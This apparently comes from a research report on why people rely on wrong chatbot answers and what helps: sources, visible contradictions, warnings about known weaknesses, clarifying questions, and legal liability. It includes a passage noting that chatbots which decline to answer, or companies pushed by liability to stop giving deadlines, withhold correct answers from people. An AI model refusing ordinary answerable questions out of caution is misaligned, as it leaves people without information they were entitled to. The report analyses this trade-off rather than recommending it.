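Explanations increase reliance on wrong answers because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is good. In the exit questionnaire, 28 of the 308 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that came without an explanation. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 28 percent wanted to ask one if the answer included an explanation, compared with 65 percent if it didn't.

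Part of the benefit of sources came from people who opened them. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. But this may be because careful people open more links. Also, 189 participants never opened a link. Some people rejected an answer because it had no sources. Checking for sources will protect people less as chatbots add links to more of their answers, including wrong ones.

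The links in the experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Journalists in the European Broadcasting Union's test found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of chatbots' answers about news, and people click the sources in Google's summaries on only 1 percent of visits, so links probably help less in everyday use.

People also rely less on wrong answers that contradict themselves. They accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. One contradictory answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, though this would not have helped Dana, whose wrong answer was consistent.

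### Describing where a system fails

A warning that names a weakness gives people a reason to doubt particular answers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some had an AI they believed to be 90 percent accurate. A third group had the same AI but also saw a note whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong, for instance that it was only 20 percent accurate on such items.

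People who had the AI with these descriptions were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, the reviews and the birds. In none of the three was their overall accuracy significantly higher than that of people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues call the descriptions promising and credit them with improvements in all three tasks, but the results are weaker than that. The study had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

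The notes helped most clearly when people had to tell apart two similar woodpeckers. People could do this on their own, did worse when the AI mislabelled the birds, and recovered when a note warned them about the error. The notes didn't help with the reviews they described, probably because people had no better way to judge them. The AI was right on only 20 percent of those reviews, so people could have been right on 80 percent by choosing the opposite of its answer.

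A note therefore works best when the person can check another source. "This chatbot often gets benefit deadlines wrong, so check your letter" would have given Dana a reason to doubt the date and a place to find the right one. It would also lead people to reject few right answers, because it would appear only where many answers are wrong. However, Cabrera and colleagues studied systems that sort items into fixed categories. To write such notes for a general chatbot, someone would have to find out where it fails and update the list of failures with every new model.

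### Chatbots that ask or decline

A chatbot that asked Dana which benefit she meant would be more likely to give her the right date. But *Is That Clear?* shows that asking questions also changes how people treat the answer. In the experiment, 180 people planned everyday things such as a trip, a car purchase or a group dinner. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies that the researchers had prepared in advance, two of which broke a stated requirement.

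People who had answered questions accepted 76 percent of the correct replies unchanged, compared with 61 percent for people who had not. They also accepted more of the faulty replies, 52 percent compared with 39 percent. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty replies was 24 points with questions and 22 without, so people became more accepting but hardly better at noticing faults. They did not report more trust in the assistant, so a trust survey would not have shown the change.

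People accepted 60 percent of faulty replies when the fault concerned the subject the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it lay elsewhere. As an example of a fault elsewhere, the chatbot could ask whether the person wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then propose one they could install but that would arrive in two weeks, when they needed it in one. If Dana's chatbot had asked for the name of her benefit and still given the wrong date, she might have been even surer of the date.

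By these figures, people will accept more wrong answers than before from a chatbot that asks questions unless it makes at least a quarter fewer errors. The SymptomAI trial suggests that this is possible, since interviewing users reduced the share of wrong lists of diagnoses from at least 41 percent to about 25 percent. The comparison is only a rough guide because the trial tested medical diagnosis, while the figures above come from shopping and travel plans. Unlike warnings and labels, questions can make the answer itself more accurate.

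A chatbot that declines to answer avoids giving a wrong answer, but it also withholds some right ones. On short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 56 fewer wrong answers per 100 than the older o4-mini and 4.6 fewer right ones. Tests that reward "I don't know" would encourage more of this. There is little evidence on how people respond. Blanchard and colleagues describe one experiment with invented customer profiles, in which an explicit statement that there was no data on a question affected whether people adopted a made-up answer. People who get a refusal may also turn to another chatbot that will guess.

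### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Warnings, labels and lessons all leave the user to catch the mistake. The law can give a company a reason to prevent mistakes by making it pay for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about fares, even though the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues infer that telling users about possible errors gives organisations only limited protection. The ruling came from a tribunal for small disputes and concerned a company's own chatbot and its own fares. A benefits office whose chatbot told Dana 60 days might face a similar argument, but the ruling does not settle who is responsible when a general chatbot gets another organisation's rules wrong.

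Regulators have also acted against exaggerated advertising. In an order finalised in early 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. The order penalises the advertising rather than any particular piece of bad legal advice. Advertising still matters for reliance because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, a company that promotes its chatbot as dependable can cancel out its own warnings.

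Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Neither requirement makes the answers more accurate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, knowing that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence.

Making companies liable for wrong answers can also deprive people of right ones. If a company must pay whenever its chatbot gives a wrong deadline but earns nothing extra for a right one, it has good reason to stop giving deadlines, including to people who have no other way to find them.

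Courts have been strict with people who pass on a chatbot's errors. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a child custody dispute, a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all her files after she submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by 14 May 2026. Most people caught filing invented citations, unlike this lawyer, have no professional training in checking them.
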